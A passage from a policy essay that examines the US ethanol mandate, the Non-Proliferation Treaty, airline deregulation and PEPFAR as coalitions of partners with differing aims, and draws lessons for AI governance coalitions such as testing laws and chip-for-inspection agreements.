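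The EPA enforces the standard with tradable credits. Roughly speaking, each gallon of renewable fuel comes with one credit, and a refiner must hand in enough credits to cover its share of the national total. A refiner that blends too little can buy credits from one that blends more than it needs.

### What the supporters wanted

Stephen Johnson, who ran the EPA in 2008, said he supported biofuels because they would make the country less dependent on foreign oil, reduce greenhouse gases and help rural communities. That year the Center for Global Development, a research institute, observed that advocates usually gave one or more of these reasons. Each reason appealed to a different group. Corn growers and ethanol producers wanted customers who were legally required to buy. Politicians worried about energy security wanted a domestic substitute for imported oil. Supporters concerned about the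 climate often saw corn ethanol as a bridge to cleaner fuels.

These ends diverged over trade policy, because only the farm group clearly needed the ethanol to be American. Someone who mainly wanted lower emissions had good reason to favor Brazilian ethanol, since most studies at the time estimated that ethanol from sugarcane reduced emissions much more than ethanol from corn. Someone worried about Middle Eastern oil might have been happy with Brazilian ethanol too. But the United States charged most importers a tariff of 54 cents a gallon, and while Congress was finishing the 2007 energy law, it was also debating whether to extend the tariff in a farm bill.

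### Food prices in 2007 and 2008

The World Bank paper *A Note on Rising Food Prices* (Mitchell 2008) reports that world food commodity prices rose 56% between January 2007 and June 2008. People rioted over food in several countries, and some governments banned food exports. Poor people in developing countries were spending about half their income on food.

Economists disagreed widely about how much biofuels contributed to the rise. Edward Lazear, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told a Senate committee that corn ethanol accounted for only 1.2 percentage points of a 43% rise, according to the National Chicken Council's *USDA Analysis Understates Impact of Ethanol Boom On Food Prices, Economist Says*. Grist's *Biofuel bombshell* reports that Mitchell attributed 70 to 75% of the rise since 2002 to American and European biofuels. Mitchell also cites estimates by the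 International Monetary Fund and an economist named Collins.

| Estimate | Prices it covers | Share due to ethanol or biofuels |
|---|---|---|
| Lazear | World food prices over a year | About 3% |
| Gecan and colleagues | US retail food, April 2007 to April 2008 | 10–15% |
| Collins | Corn, 2006 to 2008 | About 60% |
| IMF | Corn | 70% |
| Mitchell | World food commodities, January 2002 to June 2008 | 70–75% |

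Much of the gap comes from measuring different things. Corn accounts for a small part of Americans' grocery bills, so even a large rise in its price adds little to them. The Chicken Council, whose members feed corn to poultry, objected that Lazear had counted only the corn that people eat directly. Mitchell counted the most, arguing that biofuels led farmers to plant less wheat, that grain stocks fell, and that governments would probably not have banned exports otherwise. But he reached his figure largely by estimating the effects of energy costs and the weak dollar and attributing most of the rest to biofuels, so any cause he missed would have inflated the figure.

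None of these figures isolates the mandate's effect. Gecan and colleagues attribute ethanol's growth mainly to high gasoline prices and older subsidies, so ethanol producers would have bought much of this corn without the 2007 law.

Texas, whose ranchers buy a lot of feed, asked the EPA in 2008 to waive half of the mandate. Forecasters expected corn to cost over 50% more than the year before. EPA administrator Stephen Johnson still refused the request in August, so the farm group kept its guaranteed market through the first serious challenge to the mandate.

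### Land use and emissions

That February, Searchinger (2008) and eight colleagues had challenged the climate argument in *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases*. They pointed out that most earlier studies had not counted the emissions from replacing corn diverted to fuel. If American farmers sell corn for fuel, exports fall and prices rise. Farmers elsewhere then clear forest or grassland to grow the missing grain, and the clearing releases carbon from plants and soil.

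The researchers modelled an extra 56 billion litres (about 15 billion gallons) of ethanol a year. This would use the corn from 12.8 million hectares of American cropland and lead farmers around the world to bring another 10.8 million hectares into cultivation. Converting that land would release an average of 351 tons of greenhouse gases per hectare, or about 3.8 billion tons in total. Leaving land use aside, a hectare of corn ethanol saves about 1.8 tons a year compared with gasoline, so 12.8 million hectares would save about 23 million tons a year. Ethanol would therefore take about 165 years (3.8 billion ÷ 23 million) to offset the emissions from the new cropland, or 167 years by the researchers' more exact calculation.

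Even under much more favorable assumptions, the payback time was 34 years. The researchers also found that growing switchgrass for cellulosic fuel on corn land would raise emissions by 50% over 30 years. Advanced fuels could therefore raise emissions too, unless producers made them from waste or from plants grown on land that stored little carbon.

In 2010 the EPA published its own analysis, which included land use. The agency projected that by 2022 corn ethanol would emit 21% less than gasoline, just enough to meet the required 20% reduction.

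Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, compared what farmers actually did from 2008 to 2016 with a simulation in which only the 2005 law applied. They estimated that the 2007 expansion raised corn prices by about 30% (95% confidence interval 5 to 70%), the area planted with corn by 8.7%, and total cropland by 2.4%. The expansion also increased fertilizer use and water pollution.

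They calculated that changes in American land use and fertilizer added 38.7 grams of greenhouse gases per megajoule of ethanol. The EPA had put ethanol's total at 73.2 grams, including a 3.8-gram saving from changes in American land use, against 93.1 for gasoline. Replacing that saving with the new estimate gives 115.7 grams (73.2 + 3.8 + 38.7), 24% more than gasoline. This result depends partly on the EPA's estimates for the rest of ethanol's life cycle. The same replacement puts ethanol's emissions 12.5% above gasoline's in California's accounts but 3% below in those of the federal Argonne National Laboratory.

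In *Comments on "Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard"*, Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues (2022), a group that included researchers from Argonne and Purdue University, objected to nearly every step of Lark's analysis. They examined aerial photographs of two counties and found that much of the supposedly new cropland had probably been idle farmland, which releases less carbon when ploughed than old grassland does. They thought Lark's team might also have overestimated soil carbon losses by a factor of two to eight on some land, counted 9 grams of fertilizer emissions twice, and credited the mandate with ethanol that companies would have made anyway.

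The EPA's figures allow a rough test of some of these objections. Removing the 9 grams leaves ethanol about 15% worse than gasoline. Halving the remaining 29.7 grams as well makes it about 1% better, still far short of the required 20%. A large saving also requires a low estimate of how much land farmers clear abroad. The EPA put emissions from this clearing at 30.1 grams and Argonne at 5.4. *Ethanol vs. Petroleum-Based Fuel Carbon Emissions* (Sarisky-Reed, 2022), an Energy Department article, reports Argonne's finding that corn ethanol emits 44 to 52% less than gasoline.

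Alarcon Falconi, Kazemiparkouhi and colleagues (2022) published a rebuttal, *Inconsistencies in domestic land use change study*, in the same journal as Lark's study. They argued that corn prices and ethanol demand rose together only from 2006 to 2010, the years Lark's team had used for its price estimate, and showed almost no correlation from 2006 to 2021. In *Reply to Falconi et al*, Lark's team answered that the question was what corn would have cost without the mandate, and that a second method gave the same result. The first point is sound, since ethanol can keep prices higher than they would otherwise be even when good harvests lower them. But the confidence interval is wide, so the effect could still be small.

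Both sides had funders with an interest in the result. According to *How the Scully study is not a credible review*, the ethanol producer POET had paid for an earlier study in which the rebuttal writers' consulting firm put ethanol's emissions 46% below gasoline's. The industry's Renewable Fuels Association noted in its *Preliminary Rebuttal to PNAS Report* (2022) that the National Wildlife Federation had funded Lark's work.

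When the EPA compared five models in 2023, their estimates of land-use change still varied significantly. Evidence could in principle settle this factual dispute, but fifteen years of research had not. In June 2025 a federal court found that the EPA had ignored its own literature review on climate change without adequate explanation when it set the volumes for 2023 to 2025. The court told the agency to reconsider but left the volumes in force.

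### The missing cellulosic fuel

Climate advocates could have accepted some bad years of corn ethanol if cleaner fuels had followed. The table compares the fuel volumes the 2007 law set for 2022 with those the EPA finally required, in billions of gallons.

| Fuel | Required saving | 2007 law | EPA's final requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn ethanol (maximum) | 20%, newer plants only | 15 | 15 |
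| Cellulosic fuel | 60% | 16 | 0.63 |
| Other advanced fuel | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | 36 | 20.63 |

The whole shortfall was in cellulosic fuel. The sugars in grass and wood are bound in tough fibres, which makes them harder to turn into ethanol than corn starch. In 2009 Gecan and colleagues reported that nobody could yet make cellulosic ethanol commercially, although the law already set a schedule for it. The Congressional Research Service also blames limited federal assistance and the time the EPA took to approve new fuels. For 2013, the law set a target of a billion gallons, but the EPA required about 800,000.

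Congress required refiners to buy more cellulosic fuel than was being produced, so the EPA had to keep waiving that requirement. Existing plants could make enough corn ethanol to fill corn's full share. As a result, corn made up 73% of the 2022 total instead of the 42% in the original schedule. Environmentalists who had accepted corn as a temporary compromise were left supporting a mandate met mostly with corn, amid growing doubts about whether it reduced emissions at all.

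### The mandate in 2026

The law's schedule of volumes ended in 2022. Since then, the EPA has had to set the volumes itself after considering the climate, energy security, food prices, rural development and other factors. Unlike the 1994 weapons ban, the mandate did not need another vote in Congress to continue.

In March 2026 the EPA required 25.82 billion gallons of renewable fuel for 2026 and 25.98 billion for 2027. It then added about a billion gallons to each year, for totals of 26.81 and 27.02 billion, to make up for part of the amount it had let small refineries skip. Neeley (2026) reports in *RFS Final Rule* that corn ethanol's share stays at 15 billion gallons. Nearly all the increase over 2025 is in substitutes for diesel, such as fuel from soybean oil, so soybean growers now benefit more from the mandate too.

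The EPA's *Detailed Fact Sheet* (2026) justifies the volumes by "putting American farmers first" and promoting energy independence. It predicts that they will bring more than $10 billion to rural economies and reduce dependence on foreign oil by about 300,000 barrels a day, but does not mention greenhouse gases. The EPA also plans to give imported fuels and ingredients only half credit from 2028, which would favor American farmers much as the old ethanol tariff did.

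The Renewable Fuels Association welcomed the rule, according to RFD-TV's *EPA Finalizes Long-Awaited "Set 2" Renewable Fuel Standards*. The Sierra Club is challenging the EPA's analysis of emissions from crop-based fuels, and the Center for Biological Diversity is suing over endangered species. Several biofuel companies and the main refiners' association have asked to help defend the rule in court, though the refiners' association has also filed its own challenge.

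The other continuing dispute is over exemptions for small refineries, which can ask the EPA to excuse them if complying would cause disproportionate hardship. Jones's *Small Refinery Exemptions Shift RFS Debate* (2026) reports that on 31 August the agency granted 29 full or partial exemptions for 2025, covering 1.76 billion credits. That was about 8% of the year's total requirement. Biofuel producers lose sales unless the EPA makes other refiners cover the difference. AgriNews' *EPA proposes reallocation of SRE volumes* (2026) reports that in October the agency proposed doing so in full, after its March rule made them cover only 70% of earlier exemptions.

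Congress is also divided over who should pay. In May the House passed a bill to allow year-round sales of gasoline with up to 15% ethanol, which the farm group wants. The bill would also cut small refining companies' obligations by 75% and stop the EPA from shifting exempted volumes to other refiners. A Senate draft would let the EPA keep shifting those volumes.

### How beneficiaries keep a mandate alive

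The ethanol mandate outlasted its original coalition partly because it helped create jobs and farm income that depended on it. American ethanol production rose from about 1.5 billion gallons in 2000 to 16 billion in 2018. By 2022 the country had more than 200 ethanol plants supporting nearly 70,000 jobs, by Sarisky-Reed's count. Because crops are expensive to transport, companies build these plants near the fields, so the jobs and the extra demand for corn reach the same rural districts. The costs are spread among everyone who buys fuel or food, few of whom lose enough to campaign against the mandate.

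A climate advocate persuaded by Searchinger's paper could stop supporting ethanol, but a plant owner with a loan to repay could not. The mandate's backers had wanted environmentalists' support to help pass the law, but they didn't need it to keep the law in force. The exemption for older plants made it easier to keep the law without that support, because new evidence about emissions could not disqualify producers already in business.

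The mandate may matter less to ethanol's survival than this account suggests. About 98% of American gasoline contains 10% ethanol, which refiners also use to raise octane. In 2025 producers made about 16.5 billion gallons, more than corn's 15-billion-gallon share of the mandate. Lark and colleagues think lowering the required volumes might have little effect now that companies have built plants and found customers. But producers still fight hard over exemptions, which suggests they expect the mandate to affect their sales or prices.

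An AI testing law would create defenders too, such as auditing firms, government laboratories and large developers that had already paid to comply. But businesses would probably defend the work they knew how to sell. A law might fund routine hacking tests and also call for a system to verify an international slowdown, even though that system would still take years to develop. The testing firms could thrive for a decade while officials kept postponing the verification system, as the EPA did with cellulosic fuel.

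## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: disarmament, peaceful use and the limits of the bargain

The supporters of scrubbers and ethanol could go back to Congress or the courts when a rule disappointed them. Governments that disagree about a treaty have no legislature above them, so they can leave a question unsettled for decades. Several proposals for AI treaties borrow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970. Of its 191 members, all but five have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and those five have promised to negotiate about giving theirs up.

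### The articles

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear state, even if it has built weapons since. In the official text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, five articles matter most:

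- **Article I** forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or to help a non-nuclear state make them.
- **Article II** forbids non-nuclear states to receive, make or otherwise acquire them.
- **Article III** requires non-nuclear states to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody has diverted it to weapons.
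- **Article IV** recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, in conformity with Articles I and II, and commits members to exchanging equipment and knowledge.
- **Article VI** commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

Some of these duties are much easier to check than others. An inspector can compare the uranium in a store with the owner's records, but nobody can measure whether a state is negotiating disarmament in good faith. The treaty requires inspections only in non-nuclear states. It is also very hard to amend, because a majority of members must approve any change, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member that sits on the IAEA's governing board.

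### What each group wanted

The Soviet Union wanted above all to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. The United States, alarmed by China's first nuclear test in 1964, wanted to stop the number of nuclear powers from growing. In August 1967 the two countries submitted identical draft treaties, which mentioned disarmament only in the preamble.

America's allies worried about their status and their industries. Harries (2015) recounts in *Disarmament as Politics* that Franz Josef Strauss, a leading West German conservative, called the treaty "a new Versailles". West Germany and Japan pressed the superpowers to commit to disarmament while also negotiating over how American nuclear weapons would protect their own countries. West Germany and Italy opposed any restriction on their civil nuclear industries.

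Countries outside the two blocs objected most to the unequal obligations. India and Sweden at first wanted a package deal in which the nuclear powers would accept specific steps, such as a ban on nuclear tests, at the same time as everyone else gave up nuclear weapons. The superpowers refused. Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, thought that insisting on such steps would amount to opposing any treaty, and Sweden eventually accepted this. India, which was already moving towards a weapon of its own, rejected that argument and never signed. Harries points out that some governments that demanded disarmament also wanted to keep a nuclear option.

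In September 1967, Castañeda proposed separate articles on disarmament and other matters. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) collects declassified American records that show how the superpowers weakened his wording while keeping his support.

| Subject | What some non-nuclear states asked for | What the treaty contains |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing civil technology | A "duty" on nuclear-weapon states (Mexico) | A promise by all members to "facilitate" exchange |
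| Enriching uranium and other fuel technology | An explicit right | No mention |
| Disarmament | Negotiations "with all speed and perseverance" on listed steps (Mexico) | Negotiations "in good faith" on unlisted "effective measures" |
| Failure to disarm | Explicit grounds for leaving the treaty (Sweden) | Conferences to review progress |
| Duration | A limited term (West Germany and Italy) | 25 years, then a vote on extension |

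The American delegation disliked "all speed" because other countries might later use the phrase to accuse the nuclear powers of breaking their obligations. Washington wanted the article to mention verification, but Moscow thought this would make the non-nuclear states suspicious, and the two settled on "effective measures". Sweden later got the words "at an early date" and "nuclear disarmament" added. The State Department agreed mainly to win votes from countries outside the blocs.

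British officials planned to present the review conferences as a chance to "hold a pistol" to the heads of the nuclear powers. Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish delegation, asked what would happen if a review found those powers' progress on disarmament unsatisfactory, which the treaty does not specify.

The superpowers also left room in the treaty for their own alliances. The United States keeps nuclear weapons in five NATO countries and trains some allied forces to use them in a war. Ifri's *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (2017) concludes that Washington and Moscow drafted the text to be compatible with these arrangements. Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, finds the wording too ambiguous to show whether placing a weapon on an ally's soil counts as a "transfer", although she thinks handing over control in wartime would clearly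 break the treaty. Russia has since benefited from the same ambiguity. In 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would put nuclear weapons in Belarus, and justified it by pointing out that the Americans had done the same for decades.

### India's test and the export rules

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water. India had promised both countries to use their help only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Engineers had hoped to dig canals and mines with such explosions, and Article V of the treaty promises their benefits to non-nuclear members. But the same device could also destroy a city, and the United States made no distinction between peaceful nuclear explosives and weapons.

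India had not joined the treaty, so it had not broken it. The countries that sold nuclear technology responded by tightening their own rules. Goodman (2026) explains in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* that they formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group that year and published guidelines in 1977 that went further than the treaty requires. The guidelines are strictest for technology used to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel.

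Enrichment increases the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%, common power reactors need about 3%, and weapons need about 90%. Most of the work of reaching weapons grade comes in the early stages. CSSS JMCNS's *NPT Briefing Book* (2019) notes that going from 0.7% to 1% can take as much effort as going from 10% to 90%. Even if it doesn't want a weapon, a country with a large civil enrichment plant has therefore done much of the enrichment needed for one.

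Developing countries complained that the suppliers were denying them the "fullest possible exchange" of technology that Article IV promises. They had given up nuclear weapons and now faced stricter rules because India, which had not, had tested a nuclear device. The suppliers added to this grievance in 2008 by exempting India from the usual conditions, which let it buy civil nuclear technology and keep its weapons. Goodman, who worked on the issue at the State Department for 30 years, replies that the treaty never obliged anyone to sell a particular technology and that there is little evidence the controls have held back peaceful programmes. He answers the complaint about access better than the complaint about fairness.

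### Iran's enrichment

Article IV neither grants a right to enrich uranium nor forbids it. According to Goodman, the negotiators left the question open deliberately. They rejected amendments that would have spelled out a right to fuel technology, while the United States assured other governments that they could enrich uranium under inspection. Leaving the question open let countries with different plans sign the same text.

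In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear work, and in 2005 its board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Iran maintained that Article IV protected its enrichment. *Does Iran Have an "Inalienable Right" to Enrich Uranium?*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, argues that the right depends on complying with the rest of the treaty, and that UN Security Council resolutions from 2006 onwards overrode it anyway. The treaty's text firmly supports the first point, but applying it raises the factual question of whether Iran meant to build a weapon.

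In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted tight limits on its nuclear program and close inspection for a period of years, and neither side had to concede anything about what Article IV meant. Burr contrasts this with a 1988 agreement in which the United States confirmed Japan's right to extract plutonium, and concludes that what the article allows a country depends partly on its political record. The first Trump administration left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%.

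On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The United States joined the campaign later that month. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reports that Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law passed in July 2025, citing security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

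Seventeen months later, inspectors still had not seen the plant. In a confidential report of 13 November, the IAEA admitted that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency's head told reporters that it had been unable to track Iran's 60% enriched uranium for about 18 months (Haberler, *UAEA Genel Direktörü Grossi, İran nükleer programında müzakerelere dönüş çağrısı yaptı*, 2026). In a joint statement on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Talks between the United States and Iran had by then stalled over what should happen to the uranium.

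Inspection had been the only part of the arrangement that could produce evidence about Iran's intentions. Iran treats the attacks as proof that accepting inspection did not protect it, while Western governments treat its refusal to readmit inspectors as grounds for suspicion. Each side can cite the treaty in its support, and neither the treaty nor the agency can make either back down.

### Disarmament: 1995, 1996 and 2017

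The treaty's first 25-year term ended in 1995. Members could then choose only between extending the treaty indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods, so the term was not a true sunset clause. According to Arms Control Today's *Disarmament*, many non-aligned members wanted fixed periods because each renewal would give them another chance to press the nuclear powers. They accepted indefinite extension in return for several promises, including a treaty to ban all nuclear tests and efforts towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

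Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but the US Senate refused to ratify it and it has never taken effect. George Bunn, who had helped negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, later criticised the United States for breaking some of the promises it had made to win the treaty's extension (Bunn, in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*). The non-nuclear states could no longer respond by refusing to renew the treaty.

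The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave them a legal argument instead. In a 1996 opinion on whether a country may lawfully use nuclear weapons, the judges unanimously added that countries must both pursue disarmament negotiations and "bring to a conclusion" those negotiations, while Article VI mentions only pursuing them. But the opinion was advisory, so no government had to obey it, and it set no date. In 2000 the nuclear-weapon states gave "an unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, as Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Abolition Scenarios* records. Within three years the United States had withdrawn its support for some of the practical steps that accompanied this undertaking.

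By Burr's figures, the United States and Russia have cut their nuclear arsenals by 85% from Cold War levels. They made most of those cuts under treaties with each other after the Cold War ended, so Article VI probably accounts for only a small part of them. The last of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

In July 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. Its supporters wrote an agreement with an unmistakable purpose, as people who want to settle the purpose first recommend for AI, but they still had to accommodate other interests. Futter and Samuel (2023) argue in *Accommodating Nutopia* that the ban would have been impossible without protecting the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Because the treaty's purpose was so clear, no country with nuclear weapons joined, and neither did any member of NATO. The ban has not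 removed any nuclear weapons, though it may make them less respectable.

### The review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026

Members review the treaty about every five years and normally adopt a final document only if nobody objects. The last three conferences all failed to adopt one. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, give the immediate causes:

- In 2015 the United States objected to a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which was one of the aims members had endorsed in 1995.
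- In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.
- In 2026 the United States and Iran could not agree on a paragraph about Iran.

The disputed paragraph in 2026 included the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", which is close to what Article II already requires of Iran. The United States insisted on keeping the wording, while Iran objected to being singled out and to the removal of language condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites. On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the document forward. The 2000 conference also nearly ended without one, when the United States and Iraq argued over a reference to Iraq's violations until 17 hours after the conference should have closed, according to the Acronym Institute.

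Disarmament was not the immediate cause of the failure in 2026, but only because the nuclear powers had already weakened that part of the text. Flatoff and Kimball report that all five worked together to remove specific commitments, even as they accused one another of building up arsenals and conducting secret tests. *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (United Nations, 2026) lists passages that negotiators deleted or softened, including criticism of countries that were expanding their arsenals, a call for a successor to New START, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean keeping nuclear weapons indefinitely. The final draft asked for "constructive dialogue" that might lead to arms control talks later. Many non-nuclear states disliked this, but the American delegation said it would have accepted the document.

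The treaty remains in force without a final document, and members will meet again in 2031.

### Nine nuclear powers instead of twenty-five

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. In 2026 there are nine. Besides the original five, they are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. South Africa dismantled its few weapons before joining in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory and joined as non-nuclear states.

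It is hard to say how much of this the treaty achieved. Kennedy was warning of a danger rather than making a careful forecast. Bombs are expensive, and Japan and West Germany had less reason to build their own because they had American protection. But a government that fears its neighbour's programme has a stronger reason to start one itself, and the treaty very likely made some difference by giving governments a way to reassure each other.

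Inspection also became normal. Before the treaty, the IAEA mostly checked particular plants or materials that a supplier wanted watched, but more than 180 countries now have agreements that cover all their nuclear material. Goodman reports that the IAEA's yearly spending on technical help for peaceful uses also rose, from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, about 50% more than growth in prices, population and membership would explain.

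American officials saw one of the treaty's main weaknesses before it was finished. A State Department analyst warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", withdraw, and quickly build a weapon, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. Withdrawal requires only three months' notice. North Korea took roughly this path, though it had broken its obligations before it left. Iran's foreign ministry promised in November 2026 to keep its obligations for as long as Iran remained a member, but that promise doesn't cover what Iran would do after withdrawing.

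### An exchange and a shared instrument

In an exchange, each party gives up one thing to get another, and the usual complaint is that someone has not kept their side of the deal. Parties that share an instrument all want the same measure, but they usually complain that someone is using it for the wrong end. The camps in the AI debate mostly share instruments. For example, neither halters nor racers regard a test of a new model as a concession to the other side.

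The treaty looks more like an exchange. The legal scholar Daniel Joyner reads it as a contract in which non-nuclear states gave up weapons in return for civil technology and disarmament. A critical review in Arms Control Today agrees with him that the nuclear powers' first drafts covered only non-proliferation, and that they added the other promises once they had to persuade the other states. But if the treaty were purely an exchange, we would expect the non-nuclear states to withdraw their promise to forgo nuclear weapons after waiting more than fifty years for disarmament, and almost none has done so.

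Harries's explanation is that, for most countries, the spread of nuclear weapons is a worse threat than the unfairness of the treaty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping its neighbours from getting the bomb is worth 10 to a country, keeping its own option to build one is worth 4, and disarmament by the nuclear powers is worth 5. If the country gives up its option, it gains 11 if the powers disarm and still gains 6 if they never do, so it stays in the treaty. The nuclear powers know this and have little reason to disarm in return. If the country valued its own option at 12, it would gain 3 with disarmament and lose 2 without it, and would have good reason to insist on disarmament first, as India did.

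The Non-Proliferation Treaty combines a ban on new nuclear powers with an exchange between the countries that had nuclear weapons and those that agreed to forgo them. Governments that wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and governments that wanted to keep a monopoly on them both supported the ban, much as halters and racers can both support keeping advanced chips from China. The ban and the inspections have lasted, but the nuclear powers have kept their weapons and so have mostly prevailed on the question of ends.

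The non-nuclear states benefited from the ban even when nobody disarmed, and that benefit, scored at 6 points, kept most countries in the treaty. Someone who wants to halt AI development could get no benefit from a control, or even be worse off, if it stops only China while American companies race ahead.

An AI agreement between governments might contain a real exchange, such as chips for inspections, and the parties could schedule what each side provides better than the negotiators did in 1968. A supplier can deliver chips a few months at a time and stop if inspectors lose access, and the buyer can suspend inspections if the chips stop coming. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the non-nuclear states gave up their weapons option at the start and agreed to wait for disarmament. Once the treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995, they could no longer threaten to renew it for only a short period.

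## Coalitions that lasted without shared aims

The alliances behind scrubbers, ethanol and the Non-Proliferation Treaty each left at least one partner with much less than it had wanted. Some other alliances between partners with different aims have worked well for years, and one satisfied both sides almost completely.

### Airline deregulation

Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly between American states and what they could charge. It admitted no new major airlines between 1938 and 1976. In *Air Transportation Deregulation*, Bailey, an economist who served on the board, describes the 1975 Senate hearings that made this a political issue. Stephen Breyer, an adviser to Senator Edward Kennedy, compared the fares for two similar trips. The 338-mile flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles cost $18.75 on an airline that flew only within California,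 where the board had no power, while the 399-mile flight from Boston to Washington cost $41.67. The Californian airline put more seats in the same kind of plane and filled a larger share of them. It averaged about 95 passengers per flight (158 seats, 60% full), compared with about 67 for American Airlines (121 seats, 55% full).

Consumer advocates supported airline deregulation because they wanted cheaper tickets, and free-market conservatives because they wanted the government to stop running an industry. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader called for abolishing the Civil Aeronautics Board, according to the Hoover Institution, although he put more effort into new consumer protection laws, which many of the conservatives opposed. The National Taxpayers Union's *Airline Deregulation at 40* (2018) also lists taxpayer groups and politicians of both parties as supporters. The main opponents were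 the large airlines and their unions, which the board protected from competition.

President Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act on 24 October 1978 (Library of Congress, 2022). The law set successive dates for ending the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over routes, ending its control over fares, and closing the board. It also assigned the remaining work in advance. The Department of Transportation got international negotiations and subsidies for flights to small towns, the Justice Department got antitrust, and safety stayed with the Federal Aviation Administration. The board closed on 31 December 1984 (Smith and Cox, *Airline Deregulation*).

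If Congress had kept the board and told it to set fares in the public interest, consumer advocates would have wanted members who forced fares down, conservatives would have wanted members who left the airlines alone, and the two groups could have fought over every appointment. Abolishing the board eliminated both the appointments and the official fares they could have fought over. A coalition partner unhappy with the result would have needed a new act of Congress to change it.

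Supporters of the passenger bill had also seen deregulation tried with air cargo. Congress removed most controls on air cargo in 1977, and Federal Express's shipments grew by 38% the following year, compared with 15% the year before. Bailey thinks this success made the passenger bill much easier to pass.

Fares in 2005 were about 30% lower than they would have been under the board's old formula, saving passengers about $28 billion that year. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* finds that consumers benefited, but that the transition was long and bumpy and not everyone gained. The argument about the industry continues, and in Senate testimony Sitaraman (2025) asked for "fresh, new ideas" to make it stable and competitive. But the two sides of the original alliance never had to fight for control of a regulator.

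The AI camps cannot copy this directly, because Congress was removing a power and the camps want to create several, which would require someone to run tests or inspect data centres. They could still copy the fixed dates and the decisions about who does what.

### PEPFAR

President George W. Bush proposed the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) in January 2003, and Congress authorized it that May. The religious conservatives and public-health activists who supported it all wanted fewer people to die of AIDS, so they had more in common than the partners in most of these alliances. But they disagreed about prevention. Many conservatives wanted the programme to teach people to wait until marriage to have sex, while many activists thought condoms and frank advice would save more lives.

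The first law dealt with this by dividing the money. According to KFF's *The U.S. President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR)* (2026), the law recommended 55% for treatment, 15% for palliative care, 10% for orphans and vulnerable children, and 20% for prevention. It also recommended that at least 33% of the prevention money, or about 7% of the total (0.33 × 0.20), go to programmes promoting abstinence until marriage. Congress made the abstinence share compulsory from the 2006 financial year.

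In 2008 Congress removed the guaranteed share of prevention money that conservatives had secured. *Global AIDS program* explains that the old spending rules had made it harder for local managers to adapt their programmes. The new law asked for "balanced funding" instead, but conservatives kept a reporting rule. Officials had to explain themselves to Congress if less than half of the prevention money in a country with a widespread epidemic went to abstinence, fidelity and similar aims. Congress also authorized $48 billion for the programme over the next five years, up from $15 billion over the first five (KFF's *PEPFAR Reauthorization* (2025)).

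Congress renewed PEPFAR for another five years in 2013 and again in 2018. By 2026 it had provided more than $130 billion, and PEPFAR estimated that it had saved 26 million lives, or about $5,000 per life. That estimate depends on what would have happened without the programme, but supporters could also cite a simpler figure, the 20.6 million people whose treatment PEPFAR supported in the 2024 financial year.

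The disagreement was easier to manage because Congress could split the money. Each year's budget paid for both drugs and abstinence programmes, and if one side thought its share was too small, Congress could adjust it at the next renewal. A halter and a racer could also split a research budget, but they could not split a decision about whether to start a particular training run.

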